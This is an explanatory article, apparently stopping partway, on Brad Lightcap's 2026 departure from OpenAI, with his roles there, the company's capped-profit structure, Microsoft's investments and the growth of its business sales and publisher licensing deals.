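# Brad Lightcap's departure from OpenAI in August 2026

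## Who is Brad Lightcap, and what did he announce on August 11, 2026?

Brad Lightcap spent eight years at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He ran its finances, then its daily business, and in his last months managed a portfolio of complex deals. On Tuesday, August 11, 2026, he told staff in a farewell letter that he was leaving "to start something new", and he posted the letter on the social network X the same day. He did not say what he was starting. He planned to stay for a few more weeks, as Forlini reported in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (2026), a news story for the business magazine Fortune.

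OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Few people outside the field had heard of the laboratory when Lightcap joined in 2018. In *What an expanded mandate means for OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap* (2025), Fortune quoted him describing it as a "sleepy nonprofit". The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the company widely known. On July 31, 2026, eleven days before the letter, the news agency AFP reported that OpenAI had more than a billion active users (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

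By then the company was also preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a public stock market. To list in the United States, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business, finances, risks and leadership. A confidential filing lets the SEC comment on a draft before the public can read it. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 and said it had not settled on a date, according to *突发：OpenAI“1号商务员工”离职，或将创业* (王, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Forlini put the company's possible value at more than $1 trillion. Parekh (2026) gave 2027 as the target for the IPO in *AI*, a newsletter post written two weeks after Lightcap's announcement.

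Lightcap's resignation drew wide attention partly because OpenAI was planning an IPO. Buyers of newly listed shares are betting partly on the company's managers, so a management change shortly before a listing gets more scrutiny than usual. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026), published the same evening, described Lightcap's exit as part of a months-long run of senior departures ahead of the planned offering.

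### The titles and the people

Four executive titles recur in Lightcap's story. The chief executive officer (CEO) leads the company and answers to its board. The chief financial officer (CFO) manages its money, which in a young company means raising funds as much as keeping accounts. The chief operating officer (COO) runs the daily business. The COO's duties vary because they usually consist of whatever the CEO wants someone else to manage, and at OpenAI they came to include sales and partnerships. The chief revenue officer (CRO) is responsible for sales. By early 2026, OpenAI had both a COO who oversaw sales and a CRO, so two executives had a claim to the same work.

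Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and CEO, had worked with Lightcap before OpenAI at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, is OpenAI's president. By late August 2026 he was running day-to-day operations while Altman remained CEO, according to Parekh, drawing on an article in The Verge.

Fidji Simo joined OpenAI from the grocery delivery company Instacart, where she was CEO, and had earlier run the Facebook app. At OpenAI she was chief executive of applications, ranking second to Altman. Axios reported in *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) that she went on medical leave for a chronic illness in April 2026. In July she moved from her full-time post to an advisory one.

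Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer and a former CEO of the workplace messaging company Slack, took over most of Lightcap's commercial duties in April. Her exit became public the same week as his, less than a year after she took the job, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (2026). Her replacement was Dali Rajic, the former president and COO of Wiz, a Google-owned cybersecurity company.

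### Lightcap's posts at OpenAI

| Dates | Post | What the post covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2022 | Chief financial officer | The company's money |
| 2022 to April 2026 | Chief operating officer | Daily business, including sales and partnerships |
| April 2026 until his departure | Head of special projects | Complex deals and investments, reporting to Altman |

Forlini gives the dates in all three rows, and Fortune's 2025 profile gives the same dates for the first two. The April 2026 date is the firmest because reporters saw the memo announcing the change. Based on that memo, Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026), published on April 3, reported that Lightcap would lead special projects and report directly to Altman. One of his main tasks would be a joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses.

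Lightcap was therefore not OpenAI's chief operating officer when he resigned, and reports that gave him that title in August were four months out of date. The mistake is easy to make because he had been COO for about four years, while the company became widely known, and "special projects" is a vague title. Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), correctly called him the company's former COO, as did 王. The error exaggerates the effect of his departure, since a COO who resigns leaves a company without its usual day-to-day manager, but Lightcap had handed that work over in the spring.

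### The farewell letter

The letter is the only first-hand account of the decision dating from August 11. Forlini quoted parts of it. The Next Web's *Brad Lightcap is leaving OpenAI after eight years to start something new* and *Meet Brad Lightcap*, a profile in the Indian weekly Open Magazine, quoted further passages.

Lightcap called the news "bittersweet" and recalled how he came to the company. Altman had introduced him to Brockman and to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and for years OpenAI's chief scientist. Their pitch, as Lightcap remembered it, was that AGI might be achievable because AI models improved predictably as they grew. The idea was relevant to a finance chief's work because a laboratory that can forecast the gain from a larger model can make a case for spending more on the next one. Lightcap added that he would not have believed anyone who told him then where the company would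 be in 2026.

He then wrote that he had had the privilege of "building the first versions of most of our operations and business ...", and listed teams "from Finance to Legal, People, CorpSec, GTM/Gov, Partnerships, and more". "People" is human resources. Forlini and Open Magazine both took "CorpSec" to mean corporate security. "GTM" stands for go-to-market, the staff who sell a product and look after the customers, developers and partners who use it. "Gov" is less clear. Open Magazine took it to mean government relations, but since a slash joins it to "GTM", it could equally mean selling AI to governments.

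The claim is large, though it is worded more carefully than some of the headlines it produced. Lightcap wrote of "first versions" and of "most" teams, which allows that other people rebuilt those departments as the company grew and that others started some of the teams. He listed no research or product groups, so the letter doesn't support crediting him with ChatGPT or the models behind it, and he didn't claim that credit. The list is also his own account of his work, written for a friendly audience, and the outlets that repeated it on August 11 took it from him.

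Lightcap was less restrained about the company as a whole. He said OpenAI had grown into "one of the most consequential companies of our time" and had gone from its first users to its billionth. The user count fits the figure AFP had reported at the end of July.

Lightcap came closest to giving a reason for leaving when he wrote that, over the previous few months, he had been thinking about "the next horizon" and about what might stand in the way of "mission success". He added that "mission success feels within sight", without defining the phrase. It could mean that OpenAI is close to building AGI, or that it is close to the harder goal in its mission statement, which is for AGI to benefit everyone. The Next Web treated the sentence as the one reason Lightcap had offered for giving up his place at a company about to go public, but one hopeful sentence is thin evidence for that reading. Together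 with his remark about obstacles, it does suggest that if the technical goal is near, the remaining obstacles may lie outside the laboratory, and a person who wants to work on them might do so from outside as well. This is an inference, since Lightcap did not make the argument himself.

Lightcap did write that there are "a few important new things the world will need to get right" in the period ahead. The reference to "the world" suggests a problem wider than one company's products, but the phrase is no more specific than that. Forlini guessed that he might have politics, infrastructure or public adoption of AI in mind. IT之家's *OpenAI高管莱特卡普宣布离职创业，奥尔特曼感谢其贡献* (2026), a short item from the Chinese technology site IT Home, reported flatly that he was leaving to found a business. That is a natural reading of "start something new" from a man who had worked at Y Combinator, but the words could equally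 describe a nonprofit, an investment fund or a policy group. 王 wrote more cautiously that the phrase might hint at a startup.

Lightcap promised to say more "soon". He told colleagues that he was "not going far", that he believed in OpenAI "more than ever", and that he would help with its mission "from a different vantage point". He would stay for the next few weeks to help with the handover. He also mentioned an old joke among OpenAI's staff, that the real AGI is the friends you made along the way, and wrote that it rang true.

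These assurances are compatible with several kinds of new venture, including one that does business with OpenAI. They are hard to reconcile with a move to a competitor, and Forlini wrote that it would be a major shock if Lightcap joined one. But they do not commit him to anything, and he described no formal tie between OpenAI and whatever he meant to start.

Lightcap did not name the venture or its field, and he mentioned no partners or investors. In the passages that outlets published, he did not complain about Altman, the April change to his own job or the company's direction. This is weak evidence that he had no complaint, because he was unlikely to air one in a message to both staff and the public while the company was preparing to sell shares. He also did not name a successor in those passages. There was little need to name one for the COO's work, since Dresser and others had held those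 duties since April, but he did not say who would take over his special projects.

### Altman's reply

Early and later reports disagreed about whether Altman had responded. In a story Fortune published at 1:56 p.m. Eastern time on August 11, Forlini wrote that neither Altman nor Brockman had commented publicly "as of this writing". The Next Web reported that no major outlet had carried a statement from Altman, and called this unusual for a chief executive who typically posts warmly about departing deputies. A reader could easily take that as a sign of a quarrel.

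Altman replied in a comment under Lightcap's post on X. IT之家 reported the comment, with an image of it, at 7:35 a.m. Beijing time on August 12 (7:35 p.m. on August 11 in New York), more than five and a half hours after Fortune's story. A few hours later, 王 quoted the reply in Chinese. In it, Altman thanked Lightcap for everything he had done, wrote that OpenAI could not have come so far without him, and said he looked forward to continuing to work together. This wording is translated back from Chinese, so Altman's original English may be phrased differently.

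The timing explains most of the conflict between the reports. Forlini described the situation in the early afternoon, and the Chinese reports described it that evening. Altman most likely posted in between, though he may have commented earlier and gone unnoticed under a busy post. Either way, his supposed silence is not evidence of a rift. His warm reply is not strong evidence of a friendly parting either. If Altman usually writes kindly about executives who leave, as The Next Web observed, he would probably have written something similar whatever had happened between them in private.

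## What did he do as OpenAI's first finance chief, from 2018 to 2022?

Lightcap was about 27 when he took charge of OpenAI's finances in 2018, judging by a January article that gave his age as 34 (Fortune, 2025). He has degrees in economics and history from Duke University, according to the Milken Institute's *Brad Lightcap*, a speaker biography he supplied himself.

The most detailed account of his next few years is *The Invisible Architect of OpenAI's Commercial Empire* (2025), an essay on a personal blog. According to the essay, he joined JPMorgan in New York as a junior analyst in June 2012 and worked on mergers and fundraising for healthcare companies. In October 2013 he left for the file-storage company Dropbox, where he became head of strategic finance. In January 2016 he moved to Y Combinator Continuity, Y Combinator's arm for investing in more mature startups, where he worked closely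 with Altman.

eFinancialCareers (2023), a careers site for bankers, gives the same sequence of employers but puts his time at JPMorgan at 18 months, where the essay's dates make it 16. The essay also credits him with nearly three years at Dropbox, though its own dates allow only two years and three months. These are small slips, but they are a reason for caution, because some larger claims about his early work at OpenAI rest on that essay alone.

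### How he got the job

According to 王's August 2026 account, which drew on CNBC reporting, Altman first asked Lightcap to find a finance chief. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with 40 employees, no product and no clear source of revenue. Lightcap interviewed more than 20 people, but none of them wanted the job. He took it himself, at first as a stopgap, and became OpenAI's first employee on the business side.

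*The Invisible Architect* says instead that Altman wanted a finance chief for Y Combinator, and that Lightcap took that post and moved to OpenAI later the same year. CNBC's version is probably better, because CNBC had interviewed Lightcap. The count of candidates most likely comes from him too, since few other people would have known it. The refusals are easy to believe, because an experienced finance executive would have been joining a small charity that could not offer the shares a startup gives its staff.

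Some reports call Sarah Friar OpenAI's first CFO, including Reuters' *OpenAI hires former Nextdoor CEO Sarah Friar as first CFO*. But OpenAI appointed her after Lightcap had held the post for four years and become COO.

### More computing than donations could buy

OpenAI's researchers had concluded that the most impressive AI systems were also the ones that used the most computing power, which is hard for a charity to pay for. The clearest evidence of this strain comes from the founders' emails, many of which became public in spring 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the emails one by one.

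In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever hoped to raise well over $100 million to begin with, because they feared the data centre alone would cost that much. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, which would have taken five years to cover the data centre, and that month he withheld his payment. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that he donated $38 million in all, according to his lawyer's closing argument.

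In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla, agreed, writing that OpenAI was burning cash and could never raise enough to compete with Google, then worth about $800 billion. Karpathy thought a for-profit company might attract the investment, but he worried that building a product would distract the researchers. Musk left OpenAI's board the next month.

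The emails also show that the plan to make part of OpenAI a business predated Lightcap, though he may have contributed to the eventual structure. Brockman suggested in July 2017 that OpenAI add a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018. That September, the founders exchanged ownership proposals, including one that gave Musk 51.2 percent. By the time Lightcap joined, the talks had broken down over how much control Musk would have.

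### The capped-profit company

OpenAI wanted to raise money from investors without giving up control. As a nonprofit, it had no owners and so could not offer investors a share of future profits. An ordinary company can, but its investors usually expect a say in how managers run it. OpenAI's solution, announced on March 11, 2019, was OpenAI LP, a new entity it described as a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019).

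OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran the business, while investors and employees shared in the returns as limited partners. Each limited partner agreed in advance on a maximum return, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. Their contracts put OpenAI's charter, which set out its mission, ahead of their financial interests, even if they lost everything they had put in. OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the front of the paperwork.

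Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The cap for the first group of investors was 100 times the sum they invested. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

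A limit that high matters only if OpenAI succeeds on an enormous scale. OpenAI said the limit suited the risk and that it expected later investors to accept lower multiples. Altman was more modest in a private email to Musk on March 6, 2019, which Courthouse News quoted. He wrote that the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". Both descriptions can be true of a risky investment that will probably lose money but has a small chance of a gain large enough to make up for it.

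Altman was still defending the decision seven years later, when he testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI converted the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints that company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

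### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in the new structure in 2019, a small part of what Altman had in mind. He told a conference that October that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*).

Much of what is known about the terms of Microsoft's investment comes from a court filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath excerpted at length in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The lawyers wrote that Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion, then settled on $1 billion in the hope that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Microsoft's return was capped at 20 times its investment, and OpenAI left that figure out of the public announcement at Microsoft's request. Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an internal email that the cap was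 larger than 90 percent of public companies.

In March 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion without announcing it, this time with returns capped at six times its investment. The 2019 agreement had licensed a single OpenAI model to Microsoft. The new one let Microsoft sell products based on any model OpenAI developed during the agreement's term, except AGI, and the two companies agreed to share the revenue. Microsoft invested a third time in 2023, after Lightcap had become COO.

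| Investment | Amount | Cap on the return | Most Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times, rising each year | $60 billion at first |

These figures come from Microsoft's and OpenAI's opponents in court. The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026, after OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about and supported the for-profit plans and had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Heath's heading gives a conflicting figure for the cap on the first investment, $500 billion, which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, had passed on to the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, after a dinner with Altman in November 2018.

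The lower figure has independent support. The maximum returns in the table add up to $92 billion, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 contained a target return of exactly that amount. The match suggests that the caps are right and that Microsoft's planners hoped to reach them.

### Lightcap's part in the deals

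Little of the published evidence connects Lightcap to this. Brockman and Sutskever signed the 2019 announcement, which does not mention him. Altman had dinner with Scott and wrote to Musk about the terms. In an October 2022 message that Heath reproduced, Altman called Reid Hoffman, an early investor and board member, "instrumental" in getting the first Microsoft deal done.

*The Invisible Architect* says that Lightcap played a central role in structuring the 2019 arrangement, but it gives no source. The claim is plausible because OpenAI LP had only about 100 employees at its launch, and Lightcap was the finance chief. The arrangement required working out what each cap would mean, negotiating it with each investor and preparing the contracts, and at most companies the CFO does or supervises that work. The finance, legal and partnerships teams he lists in his farewell letter would have handled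 most of it, though his list includes neither the capped-profit structure nor the Microsoft investment.

The court documents Heath selected do show Lightcap doing this kind of work later. In November 2023, while Microsoft was discussing hiring Altman and most of OpenAI's staff, Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella an estimate that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. He was COO by then, but he evidently still knew in detail who owned what.

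### The first paid API

In 2020 OpenAI launched an application programming interface (API) for GPT-3, a language model that came before ChatGPT, and charged developers based on usage. The API let developers' programs use GPT-3 over the internet, so a developer could build a writing tool, for example, without having to train or run a model.

*The Invisible Architect* calls the API OpenAI's first real source of revenue and puts its early sales at a few million dollars a year. That would be less than 1 percent of Microsoft's first investment, so the API did not come close to solving the problem that Lightcap had joined to work on. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, it said that it would focus exclusively on new AI technologies and not on commercial products, but about a year later it was selling one. Microsoft's wish for OpenAI to commercialize its work may be part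 of the reason, though the cost of computing would also have given OpenAI reason to do so.

The essay lists "the earliest commercial offerings" among the things Lightcap built, again without citing a source. A finance chief would normally help with pricing and contracts, but whether Lightcap made those decisions is undocumented.

According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI had to bring in $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion, and OpenAI responded by expanding the team that took its products to market. Negotiations over that investment began in the summer of 2022, after Lightcap had become COO in May.

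### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Lightcap's role is clearer at the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies that use AI. His Milken Institute biography says he manages the fund. *The Invisible Architect* puts its size at $175 million and says he ran it with Ian Hathaway, with Lightcap and Altman making most of the day-to-day decisions. The work resembled what he had done at Y Combinator.

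The fund announced its first group of companies in December 2022. They included Descript, which makes software for editing audio and video, and Mem, which makes a tool for organising notes. OpenAI had led funding rounds of $50 million for Descript and $23.5 million for Mem the month before. Those totals include other investors' money as well as the fund's.

The fund's ownership later caused trouble on OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, a former director, described the episode in a deposition that Heath excerpted. Founders and investors at a dinner asked another director, Adam D'Angelo, how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts of interest. He did not know, so he emailed the board and possibly some other executives. The directors learned from the replies that Altman was, as Toner understood it, the fund's owner.

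Toner said one concern was that OpenAI was giving the fund's companies its engineers' time and expertise, while the benefit might not go back to OpenAI's investors. The other was that Altman had not told the other directors about his stake in the fund, even though he was supposed to be an independent director, which on OpenAI's board meant having no financial interest in the company.

The seriousness of the second concern depends on what Altman owned. A person can legally own the entity that controls an investment fund without being entitled to the fund's profits. In the excerpt, Toner called him the owner and said he had a financial stake, but she did not say what he stood to earn. She was also not a neutral witness, having played a key part in the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023. But even if he earned nothing, as owner he would have controlled a fund that carried OpenAI's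 name and drew on its staff, so the directors had good reason to want to know about his ownership.

In the testimony Heath published, Toner did not accuse Lightcap of anything or name him as one of the executives D'Angelo wrote to. As the fund's manager, he very probably knew who owned it. There is no record of whether he thought the board already knew, or whether it was his job to tell them.

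## How did he build OpenAI's sales and partnerships as COO?

When Lightcap became COO in May 2022, OpenAI sold access to its models through an API and had about 15 people selling it. By early 2026 the company was taking in about $2 billion a month, more than 40 percent of it from businesses. Lightcap oversaw the commercial side for nearly all of that time, but other people led the sales teams, and ChatGPT attracted customers faster than those teams could respond to them.

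### What businesses buy

OpenAI charges API customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. Customers pay for both the tokens they send to a model and the tokens it produces. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, an online shop whose automated help desk used 200 million tokens a month would pay $1,000, or $2,000 if shoppers asked twice as many questions. API revenue can therefore grow without a new sale. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

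OpenAI charges for work subscriptions to ChatGPT by the "seat", meaning per employee with an account. The Decoder reported that it released ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, in August 2023 after testing it with 20 companies, including the payments firm Block and the design software maker Canva. Customers could keep OpenAI from training its models on their data, according to CryptoSlate's *ChatGPT enterprise users grow 4x to 600k in less than a year*. That mattered to companies whose staff might paste contracts or patient records into a chat window. In January 2024 OpenAI added a simpler plan that smaller firms could buy online without speaking to a salesperson.

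The biggest customers negotiate their own contracts, which can combine seats with API use and give a discount in return for a commitment to spend a certain amount. Some contracts also include joint work, as when the toy company Mattel agreed in June 2025 to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise and develop AI products with OpenAI for brands such as Barbie and Hot Wheels, according to Business Chief's *How Is OpenAI’s CEO Leading Enterprise With New Alliances?*. OpenAI also offered ChatGPT to US government agencies for $1 a year, according to TBPN Digest's *Brad Lightcap on GPT-5's cross-industry impact, productivity gains, and OpenAI's enterprise adoption* (2025). It gave up nearly all the immediate revenue, presumably in the hope that the agencies would pay more later.

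Microsoft also competed with OpenAI in selling OpenAI's models. Its investment gave it the right to build products on them, so salespeople from both companies could pursue the same customer. Microsoft formally listed OpenAI as a competitor, according to AllMind AI's *The man behind OpenAI's global expansion*, a machine-written summary of a 2025 CNBC profile of Lightcap. The Stack reported that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, later wrote that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational" but had also limited the company's ability to reach businesses that buy their AI through Bedrock, an Amazon service.

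### How a sale works

The API and ChatGPT Enterprise attracted different buyers. In *How We Built ChatGPT Enterprise’s Sales Team from Absolute Zero*, Maggie Hott describes API customers as mostly technology chiefs and developers, who asked about the models' settings and how many requests they could send. ChatGPT Enterprise buyers were finance chiefs, human resources heads and business unit managers, who asked about productivity, legal compliance and how to get staff to change their habits. OpenAI hired Hott in early 2023 to sell ChatGPT Enterprise, and she built a separate team for the new product instead of retraining the API salespeople.

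When a bank is considering ChatGPT for 5,000 employees, for example, sales development staff usually make the first contact and find out whether the bank has a specific use in mind and someone with the authority to pay. An account director then takes over the sale and finds out who else at the bank has to agree. Technical specialists prepare a demonstration based on the bank's own work, and the bank's security staff examine how OpenAI handles data.

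If they are satisfied, a group of employees tries the product for 30 to 60 days, using measures of success both sides set beforehand. The account director turns the results into a financial case for the bank's executives, and the two sides then negotiate the contract. The whole process took four to six months on average, according to Hott.

The work continues after a bank signs a contract, because the bank will probably not renew if its employees ignore ChatGPT. Customer success staff help the bank introduce the product and find more uses for it. Account directors try to sell the bank more seats, and an OpenAI job advertisement reposted by The Rundown AI describes the job as "landing and growing" the largest customers. Developer relations staff do a similar job for programmers who use the API.

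OpenAI also relies on outside firms to install its products. Hott names Deloitte, Accenture, IBM and PwC among its partners. In a job advertisement for a manager of joint sales, OpenAI wrote that customers' success increasingly depended on its sales staff and partners working together. In the August 2025 interview that TBPN Digest summarised, Lightcap argued that the established firms could not expand AI installation effectively and pointed to newer firms that specialise in AI.

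### From about 50 people to more than 700

Lightcap expanded OpenAI's go-to-market team from about 50 people to more than 700 by mid-2025, according to 王, who drew on CNBC. The larger figure included customer success, developer relations and strategic partnerships staff as well as sales representatives.

The starting date is less certain. AllMind AI's summary and *The Invisible Architect* both state that the growth took 18 months, which would mean a team of 50 around the start of 2024. But Aliisa Rosenthal, then head of sales under Lightcap, told VentureBeat's Sharon Goldman in early 2024 that the team had almost 150 people, up from about 15 when she joined in 2022 and perhaps 30 when ChatGPT came out that November.

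Hott remembers fewer than 10 people in early 2023 and 500 two years later, which fits neither account. *How OpenAI went from $10M to $10B ARR*, by Peak XV, an investment firm that interviewed Rosenthal, describes growth from four sales representatives to more than 300 people. Some of these counts probably cover only part of the team. Rosenthal's early figures are the most useful because she gave them while running the sales team. CNBC's figure of 50 would fit them if it dated from early 2023 instead of early 2024. In all the accounts, the team grew from a few dozen people at most to several hundred within about three years.

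Several people can claim credit for building OpenAI's sales and partnerships. Zack Kass became head of go-to-market in 2021, while Lightcap was still finance chief. Kass built sales, solutions and partnerships teams before ChatGPT came out, and he left in 2023. Lightcap's farewell letter refers to building the "first versions" of the go-to-market and partnerships teams, but that was Kass's job, though Lightcap may have supervised him.

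Rosenthal came from the software company WalkMe. A friend at OpenAI introduced her to Altman, who told her he did not know exactly what sales would look like. Hott built the ChatGPT Enterprise team. By 2024 Giancarlo Lionetti was chief commercial officer and explaining the company's sales plans to The Information. Dresser joined in December 2025 to oversee global revenue strategy (OpenAI, 2025) and reported to Lightcap (eWeek, *OpenAI Hires Former Slack CEO*, 2025). CEO Insights India reported that OpenAI later brought back Barret Zoph, a former research executive, to lead its push for business customers.

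Rosenthal told Goldman that Lightcap didn't micromanage his managers and "lets them run their franchise". If she proposed something, he would tell her to try it and come back with the results. Few employees would criticise their boss to a reporter, but her description is specific and suggests that Lightcap hired and backed the people who designed the sales operation more than he designed it himself.

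One example is the account associate, a job Rosenthal created in July 2023 because so many companies were writing in. Associates answered companies' first enquiries and could handle technical questions, which ordinary junior sales staff often can't. By early 2024 there were 10, and Rosenthal planned to have 20. Her salespeople also worked without quotas or commission. This is rare in software sales, where much of a salesperson's pay usually depends on the contracts they sign.

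### Revenue and customers from 2022 to early 2026

Published figures for OpenAI's revenue mix two measures. Revenue earned is what the company took in over a calendar year. Annualised revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what the company has earned. OpenAI's annualised figures also exclude large one-time deals and licensing revenue from Microsoft, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

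| Year | Revenue earned | Annualised revenue | Business customers | Business share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $28 million | About $10 million early on | Mostly startups and developers | Most of it |
| 2023 | About $1 billion (forecast) | $2 billion at year-end | About 260 companies and 150,000 users on ChatGPT Enterprise by early 2024 | No public figure |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $6 billion at year-end | More than 600,000 ChatGPT Enterprise users by spring | Small |
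| 2025 | About $13 billion | $12 billion in July, more than $20 billion at year-end | 5 million seats in August; later, 7 million seats and 1 million paying businesses | No public figure |
| Early 2026 | Year not over | $25 billion | No comparable figure | More than 40 percent |

The figures for revenue earned in 2022 and 2025 come from news reports by The Information and CNBC. Sarah Friar, who became OpenAI's finance chief in 2024, published the year-end annualised figures in January 2026. The $10 million starting point comes from Peak XV. The 2024 result comes from a summary by AllMind AI, which also puts that year's loss at $5 billion. AI Magazine's *Inside OpenAI's Pivot from Chat to Enterprise Software* reported the $25 billion. The July 2025 figure comes from *The Invisible Architect*, which is often unreliable, but the amount falls between the year-end figures for 2024 and 2025.

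The gap between annual revenue and annualised revenue was largest in 2025. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in revenue that year but finished it with annualised revenue above $20 billion, because sales were much higher in December than in January.

The customer counts also measure different things. The 260 companies and 150,000 users that Rosenthal gave Goldman were for ChatGPT Enterprise alone. Lightcap supplied the 600,000 in an interview for Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Enterprise quadruples user numbers in first quarter*. TBPN Digest attributes all 5 million seats in August 2025 to ChatGPT Enterprise, but CEO Insights India calls them "business users". The number probably includes the cheaper plans. The newsletter What Did OpenAI Do This Week reported 7 million seats and a million paying businesses later that year. The million includes companies that pay only for the API.

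In 2022 ChatGPT was still free, and most of OpenAI's small revenue came from companies and developers using the API. Millions of individuals then subscribed, and The Information reported in 2024 that they accounted for the "vast majority" of the company's revenue. By early 2026 businesses' share of revenue had risen above 40 percent, and OpenAI expected it to equal the consumer share by the end of the year. With annualized revenue at $25 billion, business customers were spending more than $10 billion a year, well above the company's entire revenue for 2024.

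### How much of the growth came from selling?

No published figures separate the revenue OpenAI's salespeople won from the revenue that would have come in anyway. The evidence for 2023 and 2024 points mainly to demand for ChatGPT that the company had not planned for. Lightcap told CNBC that OpenAI's executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. Rosenthal called ChatGPT a side project, meant to gather data and feedback while the company concentrated on GPT-4, its next large model.

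After ChatGPT launched, the sales team spent much of its time answering enquiries. Businesses sent more than 10,000 a day, according to Peak XV, which would have been more than 30 per person even for a team of 300. In late 2023, Lightcap told CNBC that "many, many, many thousands" of companies were waiting for ChatGPT Enterprise, The Decoder reported. He also said that 92 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had used ChatGPT, up from 80 percent in August. OpenAI had based the August figure on accounts registered with corporate email addresses, so a company could count as a user before its management had bought anything. Still, ChatGPT was easier to sell to companies whose employees already used it.

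OpenAI was slow to give those employers something to buy. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, Rosenthal recalled asking for an enterprise version for nine months before she got approval. In January 2024, OpenAI introduced a self-service plan that firms could buy on its website instead of through a salesperson. The plan grew much faster than ChatGPT Enterprise, especially among small and medium-sized firms, and took some customers away from it.

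Nearly all of OpenAI's million paying businesses must have bought a cheaper plan or an API account without going through a salesperson. In mid-2025 OpenAI was signing nine new enterprise clients a week, according to AllMind AI. At that rate it would have needed more than 2,000 years to reach a million.

But a bank buying thousands of seats can spend as much as many small firms combined, and banks seldom buy software through a web page. The sales team's contribution is easiest to see in these deals, because a large company may want a security review, a trial and changes to the contract, and somebody at OpenAI has to handle each of them. Rosenthal told Fortune (2026) that AI salespeople were selling a new technology that is "scary" and that people don't understand.

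Hott said the team won more than 60 percent of the deals it competed for, raised the average contract to five times its earlier value, and saw more than 95 percent of enterprise customers expand their use within a year. These results are impressive if accurate, but Hott is a sales leader reporting on her own team, and her headcounts do not match her colleagues'. A high win rate is also easier to achieve when most customers approach the seller first.

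The rise in the business share of revenue since 2024 is better evidence, because business revenue grew faster than consumer revenue, which was also growing quickly. Some of that growth came from better models and from coding tools such as Codex, which developers could adopt without a sales call. It seems fair to credit ChatGPT's popularity with most of the growth up to 2024, and the sales team with a larger part of what followed, particularly the big contracts. Lightcap's contribution was to expand the team quickly enough to handle those contracts.

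### News publishers

Lightcap also oversaw partnerships, and some of the most visible were with news publishers. OpenAI needs text to train its models and up-to-date reporting to answer questions about current events. Publishers objected that AI companies were using their work without paying. OpenAI had already begun to buy licences when The New York Times sued it and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023.

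In July 2023 the Associated Press agreed to license part of its archive to OpenAI. Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Politico and Business Insider, followed that December. Its agreement let OpenAI train on its material and let ChatGPT summarise its articles, including some behind a paywall, with links to the originals. The Financial Times, which was already paying for ChatGPT Enterprise, signed in April 2024. The largest publicly known deal was with News Corp in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology.

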